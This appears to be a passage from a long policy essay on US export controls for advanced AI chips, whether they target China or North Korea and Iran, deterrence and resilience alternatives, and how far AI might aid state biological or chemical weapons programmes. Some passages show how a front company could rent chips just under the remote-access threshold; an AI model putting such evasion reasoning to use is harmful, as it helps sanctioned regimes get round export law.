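It takes about 750 H100s to reach the threshold, or 758 by The National Law Review's more precise count. With newer chips, it takes only 334 B200s or five of Nvidia's large GB200 racks. The threshold is less than half the yearly allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule, but that allowance limited shipments to a single customer, while the threshold measures access.

An operator can't stay under the limit by dividing the chips between linked data centres. For example, a Chinese company might rent 400 H100s at one site in Japan and 400 at another, with the operator running both sites as a single pool. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they provide about 12.7 million. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that a digital connection is enough to link two sites.

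Whether the rule covers a customer depends on where the company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. A Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese. The rule can also apply when the data centre's direct customer is based elsewhere but trains models for a company in a D:5 country or supplies it with models.

A chip seller has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the centre will not or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Under these rules, "knowledge" also includes being aware that a forbidden use is highly probable. After the sale, an operator that starts renting too much computing power to covered companies needs authorisation for the change, even if it had no part in the original purchase.

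BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. BIS may add more countries, and it may punish governments that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

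The rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to have foreign factories make the advanced chips they design. Factories now need a licence to deliver certain chips unless the designer is on an approved list or meets other conditions.

**Model weights.** The government formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the other parts removed, including the country tiers and a programme for approving foreign data centres in advance.

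BIS will judge applications for remote access case by case for all of D:5, whereas direct sales face a presumption of denial. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips there have not been exported.

BIS claims that part of the restriction has applied since October 2023. It says the wording adopted then, which covered chips sent "for an entity" in China or another listed country, always applied where such a company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Many companies had read the wording more narrowly, and BIS now invites those that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable".

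It is also unclear whether BIS has the legal power to regulate remote access. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to grant that power, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for it, apparently because the agency thought it needed the new authority.

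In an unusual statement, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who told the press, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale takes the announcement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

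In early December 2026, officials were still accepting comments, which were due by 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve covered companies above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

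### What the chip rules added for North Korea and Iran

The chip rules of October 2022 changed very little for direct sales by American companies to North Korea and Iran. American law already required a licence to send North Korea almost anything except food and medicine, and it banned most exports of goods and services to Iran.

The older embargoes covered some foreign-made goods, but the 2023 rule gave BIS clearer authority over advanced chips made abroad, wherever the seller was based. A dealer in a third country who supplied an Iranian company's overseas branch could now violate the chip rules even if no American took part.

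Licence requirements for exports to third countries probably matter more, since a regime under embargo has to buy through intermediaries. When a seller needs permission to ship to Malaysia, officials can ask about the buyer before the chips leave. The government adopted the measure because of China, but officials might also discover a North Korean front company this way.

The remote-access rule adds less than the inclusion of both countries suggests. A North Korean front company could rent 700 H100s from a foreign data centre that has 10,000 of them, and the supplier would not need a licence under either chip rule if the centre had no other customers from D:5 countries. The 700 chips provide about 11.1 million TPP, just under the remote-access threshold, and make up only 7 percent of the centre's capacity, well below the 50 percent that would trigger the older control. Other sanctions may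 still forbid the arrangement. A weapons laboratory could run a few copies of a stolen model on far fewer chips.

The effect of ending the control on model weights is harder to assess. A licence requirement does not prevent theft, and the general embargoes probably still make it illegal to send unpublished weights to North Korea or Iran. The greater loss may be the security conditions that the AI Diffusion Rule would have imposed on data centres abroad. If a developer runs its best model in a poorly guarded foreign data centre, North Korean hackers have another place to steal it from.

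### China's part in the policy

Most of the chip rules would have little purpose if they did not have to cover China. BIS would have much less reason to require licences for Brazil and Malaysia, to restrict chips that Chinese engineers design, or to measure the computing power that foreign data centres rent to companies in embargoed countries. Removing North Korea and Iran from the policy would require few changes to the rules, because the older embargoes would still cover both countries.

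An exemption in the November rule also suggests that the rule is aimed at China. The licence requirement does not apply to computing power that a company uses only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop or videos on a social network, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. China has large companies in both businesses. North Korea has no internet companies of that kind selling to the world, so the exemption would be odd in a rule written for it.

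Outside observers have described the policy in the same way. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* lists cutting off China's access to advanced AI chips as the first of three aims of the 2022 and 2023 controls. Before the November rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that the rule would stop Chinese AI companies from using chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster sees the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power for military and civilian frontier AI.

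Officials may still be concerned about a North Korea with advanced AI. Embargoes already barred sales to Pyongyang, so officials had little reason to dwell on it when they explained the chip rules. The stated aim of the November rule, as quoted by Holland & Knight, is to stop "certain foreign actors" from using American computing power to threaten national security. That wording covers extortion by a small state, but it also covers almost any other hostile use of a computer, so it is weak evidence of what the drafters feared.

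The rogue-state rationale has some influence on the policy. It helps explain the 2025 warnings about weapons of mass destruction, and it may be one reason BIS applied the rules to all of D:5 rather than to China alone. But using an existing list was also convenient, and covering the other embargoed countries made it harder for Chinese companies to work through them.

If BIS had designed the rules around North Korea, it would probably have chosen a much lower threshold for remote access and a presumption of denial. It would also have had a stronger reason to keep security conditions for model weights abroad.

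## The case for relying on deterrence or resilience instead

Most critics of an embargo accept that AI could make hostile regimes more dangerous. Some think the threat of retaliation would restrain those regimes anyway. Others expect dangerous AI to spread no matter what exporters do, and want governments to focus on defences.

### Deterrence as a policy

Deterrence relies on rulers wanting to stay in power. A dictator who attacks a nuclear-armed enemy risks losing his capital, army and government. If North Korea used AI to design a new pathogen, Kim Jong Un would have another way to kill a great many people, but the threat of retaliation would still give him a reason not to use it.

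American intelligence agencies similarly wrote in 2025 that Kim sees his strategic weapons as "a guarantor of regime security", according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korean leader has 'no intention' of negotiating away nuclear weapons* (2025). The Director of National Intelligence added that Kim wants at least tacit recognition as a nuclear power, so survival is not his only aim.

Mearsheimer and Walt (2002), in *Can Saddam Be Contained?*, defended deterrence four months before the United States invaded Iraq. Supporters of the war said Saddam Hussein was too reckless to deter, citing his use of chemical weapons against Iran and Iraq's own Kurds. Mearsheimer and Walt replied that neither could retaliate in kind. In 1991, while an American-led coalition was destroying his army, Saddam fired missiles with conventional warheads at Israel and Saudi Arabia but did not use his chemical weapons.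 Senior Iraqi officials later said that veiled American nuclear threats had deterred him. In 1994 he moved troops to the Kuwaiti border but backed down when the United States sent reinforcements.

After the invasion, a commentary published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, drew on this history to argue that the United States should concentrate on deterring rogue states from using weapons of mass destruction, because the danger lies in their use rather than their possession. Condoleezza Rice had taken the same position in 2000, before she became national security adviser, saying that any attempt to use such weapons "will bring national obliteration".

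Under a policy of deterrence, governments would announce that they will treat a mass-casualty attack designed with AI like any other. They would need laboratories and intelligence services able to trace an attack to its source. They would also have to convince the regime that they will leave it alone if it holds back, because a threat does not restrain a ruler who expects to be attacked anyway.

The Iraqi evidence is useful but limited. It concerns one leader and depends partly on what his own officials said afterwards. The coalition in 1991 was also fighting to free Kuwait, not to overthrow Saddam. Mearsheimer and Walt thought he had no incentive to use weapons of mass destruction against the United States "unless his survival is threatened". The United States overthrew him in 2003, but he had no such weapons left by then, so that war could not show whether he would have used them to survive.

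Supporters of an embargo can answer that a falling regime is the one they worry about, and that they want it to have as few weapons as possible when it falls. They can also repeat that an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. Both points are reasonable, but neither is a reason to give up on deterrence, because a country can use both policies at once, as the United States has done with North Korea for decades.

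### What the Iran war changed

The 2026 war with Iran has made the deterrence position harder to defend. The United States struck roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties, according to *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (Bennett, 2026). The two countries had unprecedented intelligence on where Iran's leaders were and killed many of them, yet the government survived. Under its doctrine, the United States promises to end the Kim regime if North Korea launches a nuclear attack. Bennett doubts that it could keep this promise, since its intelligence on North Korea's leaders will almost certainly never be as good as it was on Iran's.

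This weakens the threat to remove a regime more than it weakens Rice's threat of obliteration, because the strikes on Iran were not nuclear. A government can also outlive its ruler, and Iran's loss of its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, is unlikely to reassure Kim about his own survival.

The war may have done more damage to the other half of deterrence, the assurance that a regime will be safe if it behaves. According to *이란은 버티고, 평양은 배웠다* ("Iran held out, Pyongyang learned") in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, analysts in Seoul think North Korea concluded that it needs nuclear weapons to survive and that the United States can change its mind at any moment, since it bombed Iran during nuclear negotiations. In March 2026 North Korea amended its constitution to let a separate body take over command of its nuclear forces, so that it could retaliate even if Kim were dead.

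North Korea's regime is so fearful that it has more reason to want new weapons, including any that AI could make possible. Supporters of an embargo will see that as a reason to keep chips away from it. Supporters of deterrence will say that attacking Iran was the mistake, and that frightening North Korea further would repeat it.

### Describing AI as a national security emergency

Some critics of Aschenbrenner think the way he describes AI adds to the danger. They draw on securitisation theory, which studies how officials and experts win support for measures people would normally reject by persuading them that something threatens their survival. The measures depend on whose survival seems to be at stake. If people think superintelligence threatens America because China might build it first, the natural response is to build it faster, but if they think it threatens everyone because nobody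 can control it, governments have a reason to hold back together.

Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, compared ten cases of warnings about a threat to all humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. He found that when governments failed to act together, the great powers had put national survival ahead of the common danger. After the Second World War, for example, they feared losing a nuclear arms race more than the weapons themselves, and the plan for international control of atomic energy collapsed.

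Critics expect the same thing to happen with AI. When one government declares that it must win, its rival has a reason to speed up, which then seems to confirm the first government's fears. Such fears can be sincere but mistaken, as Americans' fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union was during the Cold War. Critics also object that Amodei treats a government's repression at home as a sign that it threatens other countries. They would judge the threat by whether the government attacks its neighbours.

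An emergency can also make a policy hard to judge. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there was very little clarity or agreement about the goal of US export controls. In her view, "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on, so they could support a policy that hurt China without deciding how to tell whether it was working.

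Ten cases are too few to show that the framing caused the failures. Governments may readily talk about humanity when cooperation requires little sacrifice, as it did with the ozone layer, and go back to talking about the nation when their weapons are at stake. Aschenbrenner could also reply that the rivalry with China would exist whatever he called it.

The criticism applies less to North Korea than to China, because North Korea is not racing to build superintelligence and calling AI an emergency will not make it race harder. But talk of overthrowing the regime might well make it speed up its weapons programmes.

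### The comparison with Iraq

Before the invasion of Iraq, President Bush warned that Saddam intended to "blackmail the world", as Mearsheimer and Walt recount. Aschenbrenner makes a very similar prediction that North Korea would hold other countries hostage. The Bush administration also treated Iraq and al-Qaeda as a single enemy. The Cato Institute called this a strategic error because deterrence works much better against a state than against a terrorist group. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise put terrorists and small pariah states into one category of rogue actors.

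The evidence is also hard to check in both cases. Much of the intelligence on Iraq was secret, so legislators and voters had to trust the officials who described it. Outsiders today depend heavily on AI companies to tell them what unreleased models can do. Iraq had no part in the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the attacks strengthened officials who already wanted to remove Saddam. A terrorist attack planned with AI could similarly strengthen people who already want a confrontation with North Korea or China.

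After Iraq, a similar dispute arose over Iran. US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that Iran posed an imminent nuclear threat, according to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Gains Combat Experience in Ukraine*.

These cases are good reasons to distrust a government that wants to start a war over a weapon it says someone else is building, but weaker reasons to distrust an embargo. Record (2004), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Preventive War, and Counterproliferation*, described the war on terrorism as really "a counterproliferation war", meaning one that uses force to stop states from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Refusing to sell chips, by contrast, involves no force and is easy to undo.

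A chip embargo is closer to the containment of Iraq than to the invasion that replaced it. The United States and its allies contained Iraq for twelve years with sanctions and, for much of that time, inspections. By 2003 Iraq had no real nuclear weapons programme. Supporters of restrictions can fairly count this as evidence that denial sometimes works, although Mearsheimer and Walt thought denial might eventually fail and were prepared to rely on deterrence if Iraq acquired nuclear weapons.

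The comparison is a stronger objection to the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect between great powers. A president who ordered a missile strike on a foreign data centre would be relying on intelligence about what its computers were doing, and that intelligence could easily be wrong.

### Cheap copies and adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that society is not ready to stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that the only solution is to keep those people from getting such AI indefinitely.

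Toner's reason is that the best models keep getting more expensive to train, but once somebody has reached a given level of ability, matching it becomes far cheaper. She says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

She therefore separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Export controls could realistically limit how many organisations assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier model may require. They can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, so they would not help if eight chips were enough to guide a novice through making smallpox.

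Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspectors would become more intrusive every year while catching less.

She wants governments to prepare during what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between a dangerous ability appearing in frontier models and its spread to everyone else. Officials could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, fund vaccines that work against many pathogens, and help power and water companies rework their security. She would lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of new capabilities and by getting better at predicting which ones are coming.

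Toner admits this might fail. If AI advances very fast, the buffer could be too short, and some defences may take too long to build. She also excludes from her argument the risk that people lose control of AI, because humanity has much less experience with that kind of problem.

She was writing mostly about terrorists and other malicious users, but her distinction is useful for hostile states too. The ability to help a weapons laboratory with one pathogen is a fixed capability, and if she is right about costs, an embargo could not withhold it for long. Staying level with the American armed forces would mean keeping up with a moving frontier, which an embargo has a better chance of preventing.

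### Resilience as the main strategy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Toner in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies, and want governments to reject nonproliferation and centre their policy on resilience, the capacity to deal with harm. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that even the high cost of training a leading model is insignificant to a nation state. They also warn that denial is brittle, because a single theft can defeat a defence that consists of keeping a model secret.

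They prefer policies that would help even if their view of AI is wrong. Early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better technical expertise in government meet this test. They acknowledge that promoting open-weight models does not, because it could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they would still pursue it cautiously.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the kind of risk calculation that supporters of restrictions use to justify insurance against unlikely disasters. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and experts' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a fair objection to a precise figure, but governments still have to choose, and a decision to allow chip sales also rests on a guess about the risk.

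*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes five steps at which a defender can intervene: a developer builds a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Chip controls act on the first two steps. The paper calls for more attention to the other three, by avoiding harmful use, defending against it, and remedying the damage.

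For an attack on a power grid, avoidance could mean detecting intruders more reliably and agreeing with other countries to prosecute them. Defence could mean using AI to protect the grid's computers, and remedy could mean spare equipment and plans for rapid repair. Bernardi and colleagues also count credible threats of punishment as a form of avoidance, so they treat deterrence as part of adaptation.

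Proponents cite GPT-3, an OpenAI model whose training in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, another company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. That level of ability became cheap quickly, but GPT-3 was far too weak to help a state weapons programme, so we can't infer from it how long dangerous levels of ability will stay expensive.

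The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) argues that export controls may slow competitors but "can't keep up with a technology that's cheap to copy". It proposes AI systems that learn the patterns of normal activity and react to departures from them, such as a phishing email or a malicious DNA design. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that the central question is increasingly how well defenders can harden their systems, rather than whether adversaries can ever obtain compute. In a paper for the research organisation RAND, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes resilience a core element of national strategy for competing in AI.

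### Defences against a state

Many of these proposals were designed to stop attackers who have to buy what they need. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. They therefore propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures could stop a terrorist who orders from a commercial supplier, but a government can run its own laboratories, make some of its own materials and use diplomats or front companies to buy the rest.

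Vaccines, protective masks and well-maintained computer systems help against any attacker, but a state can get around them more easily than other attackers can. It can study which vaccines its enemy has stockpiled and choose a different pathogen. Amodei believes that attackers have a lasting advantage in biology, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. If they are right, resilience will reduce deaths but won't make an attack pointless.

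Resilience has an important advantage over deterrence because it doesn't depend on identifying the attacker. A mask protects its wearer even if nobody ever learns who released the disease. Resilience should also make extortion less rewarding, since a country that can restore its power grid in two days has less reason to pay someone who threatens to switch it off.

### What restrictions cost

**Harm to third countries.** The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have put most of the world in a middle group with limited access to chips. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, each country in this group could have imported the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, worth roughly $1.25 billion. The limit was set in units of computing power, so it would have allowed only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer, more powerful GB300 chips. Malaysia stood to lose most, because analysts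 expected its data centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027.

CSIS predicted that such countries might gradually build AI industries good enough to end their dependence on the United States. The rule's control on model weights would not have applied to published models, which gave developers a reason to publish. That would be a serious defect in a policy meant to keep dangerous models from hostile regimes.

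Supporters of broad controls have two replies. CSIS itself grants that offending these countries might be acceptable if the danger is severe and artificial general intelligence is only two or three years away. Part of Malaysia's boom also came from the customers that the controls were meant to stop. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, or about 18 percent of the projected total. The objection is still a good argument against rationing chips worldwide to keep a few from North Korea. An embargo on North Korea alone would do Malaysia almost no harm, but it would be easier to evade through Malaysia than broad controls would.

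Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that US chip controls were "at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation" as to have contained it. It presents DeepSeek's success as a dilemma for Washington. If the company managed without restricted American chips, those chips were not essential, and if it obtained them illegally, the controls did not work.

A third possibility is that DeepSeek had some restricted chips and would have done better with more. Phenomenal World dates China's push for self-sufficiency to the first Trump administration, before the 2022 chip rules, so the controls cannot be its only cause. The forecast for Huawei that Anthropic cites suggests that any boost the controls gave Chinese chipmaking has not yet closed the gap.

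But for North Korea and Iran, the size of that gap matters less than whether they have another supplier. A Chinese chip industry that needed nothing from the United States could sell to them without an American licence, and even a small share of its output might be enough for a weapons laboratory.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies may build powerful AI, everyone else will depend on the same few models. A flaw in one model would expose thousands of products at once, much as computer worms once spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. Only those companies' researchers would have enough access to study the models' safety.

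They also fear for civil liberties. They call chip export controls "a modest intervention", but expect governments serious about nonproliferation to go on to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps limit where AI researchers can travel. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

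The reply is that a government can have some of these powers without the others. Refusing to sell chips to North Korea gives the US government very little control over its own citizens, and Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing to protect privacy. This reply is weaker for broader proposals. A ban on publishing expert virology models would restrict lawful researchers, and Aschenbrenner's plan would give one government and its contractors control of the world's most powerful technology. Supporters would say this is still safer than letting hostile dictators have it too.

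### Buying time and using it

Much of the disagreement disappears once supporters of denying rogue states computing power admit that this only delays them, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Both they and Toner would use the delay to build defences. Lennart Heim, a leading author of the paper by Sastry and colleagues on governing AI through its hardware, also co-wrote the paper in which Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to restrictions.

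Suppose a dangerous ability will reach a hostile regime 18 months after it appears in a frontier model, and the defences against it take 24 months to build. The regime then has six months to use it before the defences are ready. A chip embargo that delayed the regime by six months would remove that gap. If nobody was building the defences, the same embargo would only postpone the danger.

So far governments have been better at restricting than at building. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to how many people have to cooperate. An administration can impose export controls on its own, whereas resilience needs legislation, money, several agencies and thousands of hospitals and utilities. They think this difference makes drastic restrictions look more attractive than they are. But the difficulty of organising resilience also counts against relying on it, because it can't protect anyone if governments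 consistently fail to fund it.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that most restrictions on AI make society less resilient, because defenders need good models too. This is a strong argument against keeping capable AI from hospitals and software companies. It has little bearing on restricting North Korea's access, because the North Korean government does not help protect hospitals or companies in other countries.

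### Evidence that could change minds

Supporters of deterrence would have to reconsider if someone carried out a mass-casualty attack with AI and investigators could not identify the attacker, or if AI allowed a small state to find and destroy the forces that would retaliate against it. The case for deterrence would be stronger if investigators could reliably trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it.

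The case for resilience depends most on how the price of a dangerous ability changes over time. If models that could help a state build a biological weapon still needed a huge data centre five years after they first appeared, denial would be worth much more than Toner or Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. Exercises could also show that the defences are too slow, for example if power companies could not stop a new kind of cyberattack even with two years' warning.

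The case for an embargo would be weaker if a model running on a few dozen chips gave a state weapons laboratory most of the help it wanted, or if North Korea already had a steady supply of chips from China. It would also be weaker if, after several years of restrictions, governments had still not built the defences that the delay was supposed to make possible.

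## Whether AI would give hostile states new biological or chemical weapons

Several governments made chemical and biological weapons long before AI could have helped them. The threat of these weapons strengthens the case for a chip embargo only if AI would help a hostile regime make ones that its own scientists couldn't, or make familiar ones much faster or more reliably.

### What hostile states can already make

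Chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993 and harmed many times that number, as Erath points out in *Time To Fund the OPCW* (2026). This happened despite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans them, and a general view that they have little military use. South Korea's defence ministry believes that North Korea, which never joined the convention, has up to 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and could make another 2,000 tonnes a year, according to The Week's *How significant is the North Korea germ warfare threat?*.

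In 2022 the US State Department said that Iran, Russia, Syria and Myanmar had failed to meet their commitments under the Chemical Weapons Convention (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, 2022). It later accused Russia of repeatedly using riot control agents in combat in Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association. These chemicals are meant to incapacitate people rather than kill them, but the treaty forbids their use as a method of warfare.

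A regime with thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons doesn't need AI to kill thousands of people. AI would make it more dangerous only by helping it develop a better weapon or a better way of using one. US intelligence agencies raised the possibility of new chemical weapons developed with AI in their 2024 threat assessment, but only as a hypothetical, according to Defense One (2026).

Biological weapons are harder to assess. The US government defines a state programme as any leadership-approved effort to acquire, develop or keep biological agents for possible use as weapons, so a country can have a programme without a usable weapon. Using this definition, the U.S. State Department (2025) concludes that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes in 2024, in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention.

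Russia's programme is the stronger of the two. The State Department thinks Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and can produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes. In 2024 Russia was still renovating a military institute where Soviet scientists had turned viruses into weapons.

The department believes that North Korea has had some biological weapons capability since at least the 1960s and can now produce bacteria, viruses and toxins for military purposes. It also says North Korea can genetically engineer biological products, and cites the country's own State Academy of Sciences among its sources. Aschenbrenner's example depends on this ability being limited, but the department did not describe it as limited in 2025. In its public findings, the department mentions only unconventional delivery devices that could be used for covert attacks,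 not missiles or bombs.

The State Department believes Iran still intends to research biological agents for offensive purposes, but does not accuse it of running a biological weapons programme. The department also believes Iran could use legitimate medical and defensive work to produce lethal agents if its leaders asked for them. It does not know whether they have ordered anyone to keep that option open, and it has trouble telling Iran's permitted research from research the treaty would prohibit. These findings predate the 2026 war, which may have changed both what Iran can do and what its leaders want.

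Only the department's entry on China mentions AI. The department judges that China can probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with biological weapons applications, but probably can't make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation. If China needs Western innovation to make such equipment, North Korea surely does too, and advice from AI can only partly make up for a shortage of equipment.

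### How much outsiders know about North Korea's programme

Public evidence on North Korea's biological weapons programme is thin. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and North Korea last filed one of the treaty's annual declarations in 1990, when it said it had nothing to report. In its *North Korea Biological Overview*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit organisation, finds no reliable up-to-date information on the programme's status. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center say the literature has "mixed levels of credibility".

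South Korea's defence ministry has made weaker claims about North Korea's biological weapons over time. In 2012 it wrote that North Korea could probably produce a variety of them, but offered no supporting evidence. By 2016 it wrote only that, according to its sources, North Korea could grow and produce various biological agents. This is a weaker claim because an agent is only the organism or toxin, which must also survive storage and reach its victims to work as a weapon. 38 North's *Why We Should be Skeptical About Recent Reports* (2019) points out this change and warns that many defectors' accounts are second-hand, implausible or repeated from the press.

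The arms-control specialist Elisa Harris reviewed 20 years of American and South Korean public statements for 38 North's *North Korea and Biological Weapons* (2020). She found nothing in the official public record to suggest that North Korea had an advanced programme, according to the summary published by the Stimson Center. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, disagreed, saying that new intelligence around 2010 had confirmed the programme was advanced.

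Official findings have also changed over time. In 2005 the State Department named Cuba and Syria among the countries possessing or pursuing biological arms, according to the Arms Control Association, and a senior official conceded that verifying compliance was a "real challenge". In 2018 the department's biological findings assessed only Russia, and in 2019 it added profiles of other countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Neither Cuba nor Syria appears in the 2025 biological findings. Secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check may justify these changes.

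North Korea's programme could be weaker or stronger than it appears. Cordesman (2018), a defence analyst, told Congress that some experts doubted the country's abilities because it lacked modern medical facilities, while others pointed out that public American estimates had understated its nuclear, missile and cyberwarfare capabilities.

Nobody can measure how much AI would add to a state's weapons programme without knowing what the programme can already do. If North Korea's programme is advanced, a good AI model would mostly give its scientists information they already have. If the programme is primitive, they could learn more from AI, but the country would probably also lack much of the equipment and industrial experience needed to act on the advice.

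### What held earlier programmes back

*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) challenges the common belief that knowledge about biological weapons passes easily from one group to another. Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has studied the American and Soviet programmes, among others. In her 2014 book of the same name, based partly on interviews with scientists from both countries, she concludes that developing these weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and that programmes rarely achieved what their governments expected, however much they spent.

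Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, learned through practice and hard to write down. Biological weapons depend on living organisms, which can behave differently when conditions change slightly or production moves to a bigger plant. A written procedure may leave out details that its author no longer notices. A new team can then follow every step and still fail, and may need someone who has done the work before to find out why.

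Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the way managers divide the work and let people share what they know can also help or cripple a programme. A contributor to an ISSF scholarly roundtable on her book attributes the weakness of the American programme to poor coordination, repeated reorganisations and low priority. The United States had excellent scientists and plenty of money, so these alone are not enough for a programme to succeed.

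The Soviet Union joined the treaty in 1975 but secretly continued its biological weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and produced working weapons. The obstacles can therefore be overcome, but a country of North Korea's size and wealth would struggle to do so in the same way.

Iraq is a closer comparison. It had oil money and trained scientists, and before the 1991 war it filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. UN inspectors later judged these weapons crude, and much of the agent would probably not have reached its victims in a harmful form. Iraqi engineers knew how to grow the organisms but not how to build good weapons around them. Iraq's chemical weapons, however, killed thousands of Iranians and Kurds.

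Secrecy also makes these weapons harder to develop. Ouagrham-Gormley found that hiding a programme restricts the flow of knowledge inside it, because scientists can't talk freely to colleagues or ask outsiders for help. She found the same constraints in small programmes, such as South Africa's and Aum Shinrikyo's, as in large ones.

In January 2024 she applied the argument to AI. She argued that new tools do not remove the barrier, because they create new problems that require new kinds of expertise (George Mason University, 2024). AI models have improved a great deal since then, and there are at least two good replies to her argument.

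AI could reduce the isolation that secrecy causes. A scientist in a closed laboratory who can't email a foreign expert could put the same question to a model running on the government's own computers. The model could draw only on what people have written down or what it could infer, but that might be far more than any one colleague knows. It could also use photographs of a failed experiment to suggest what went wrong.

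The other is that some hands-on skills may be easier to learn than experts assume, and there is now experimental evidence for this.

AI would not fix a badly run weapons programme. If officials punish bad news, scientists will report success whether or not the weapon works, and an AI system that receives false results will give bad advice. AI seems likely to help well-organised programmes more than dysfunctional ones, which is a reason to doubt that all pariah states would benefit equally.

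### The laboratory trial of novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the best public experiment on AI and laboratory skill, held in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the classifiers that block dangerous requests turned off. The other 76 used the internet without AI.

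Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each, over eight weeks, to work on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory and received safety training but no scientific instruction or written procedures. They had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

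Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial mainly by how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to mean anything, and the result gives no sign that AI turned novices into competent virologists.

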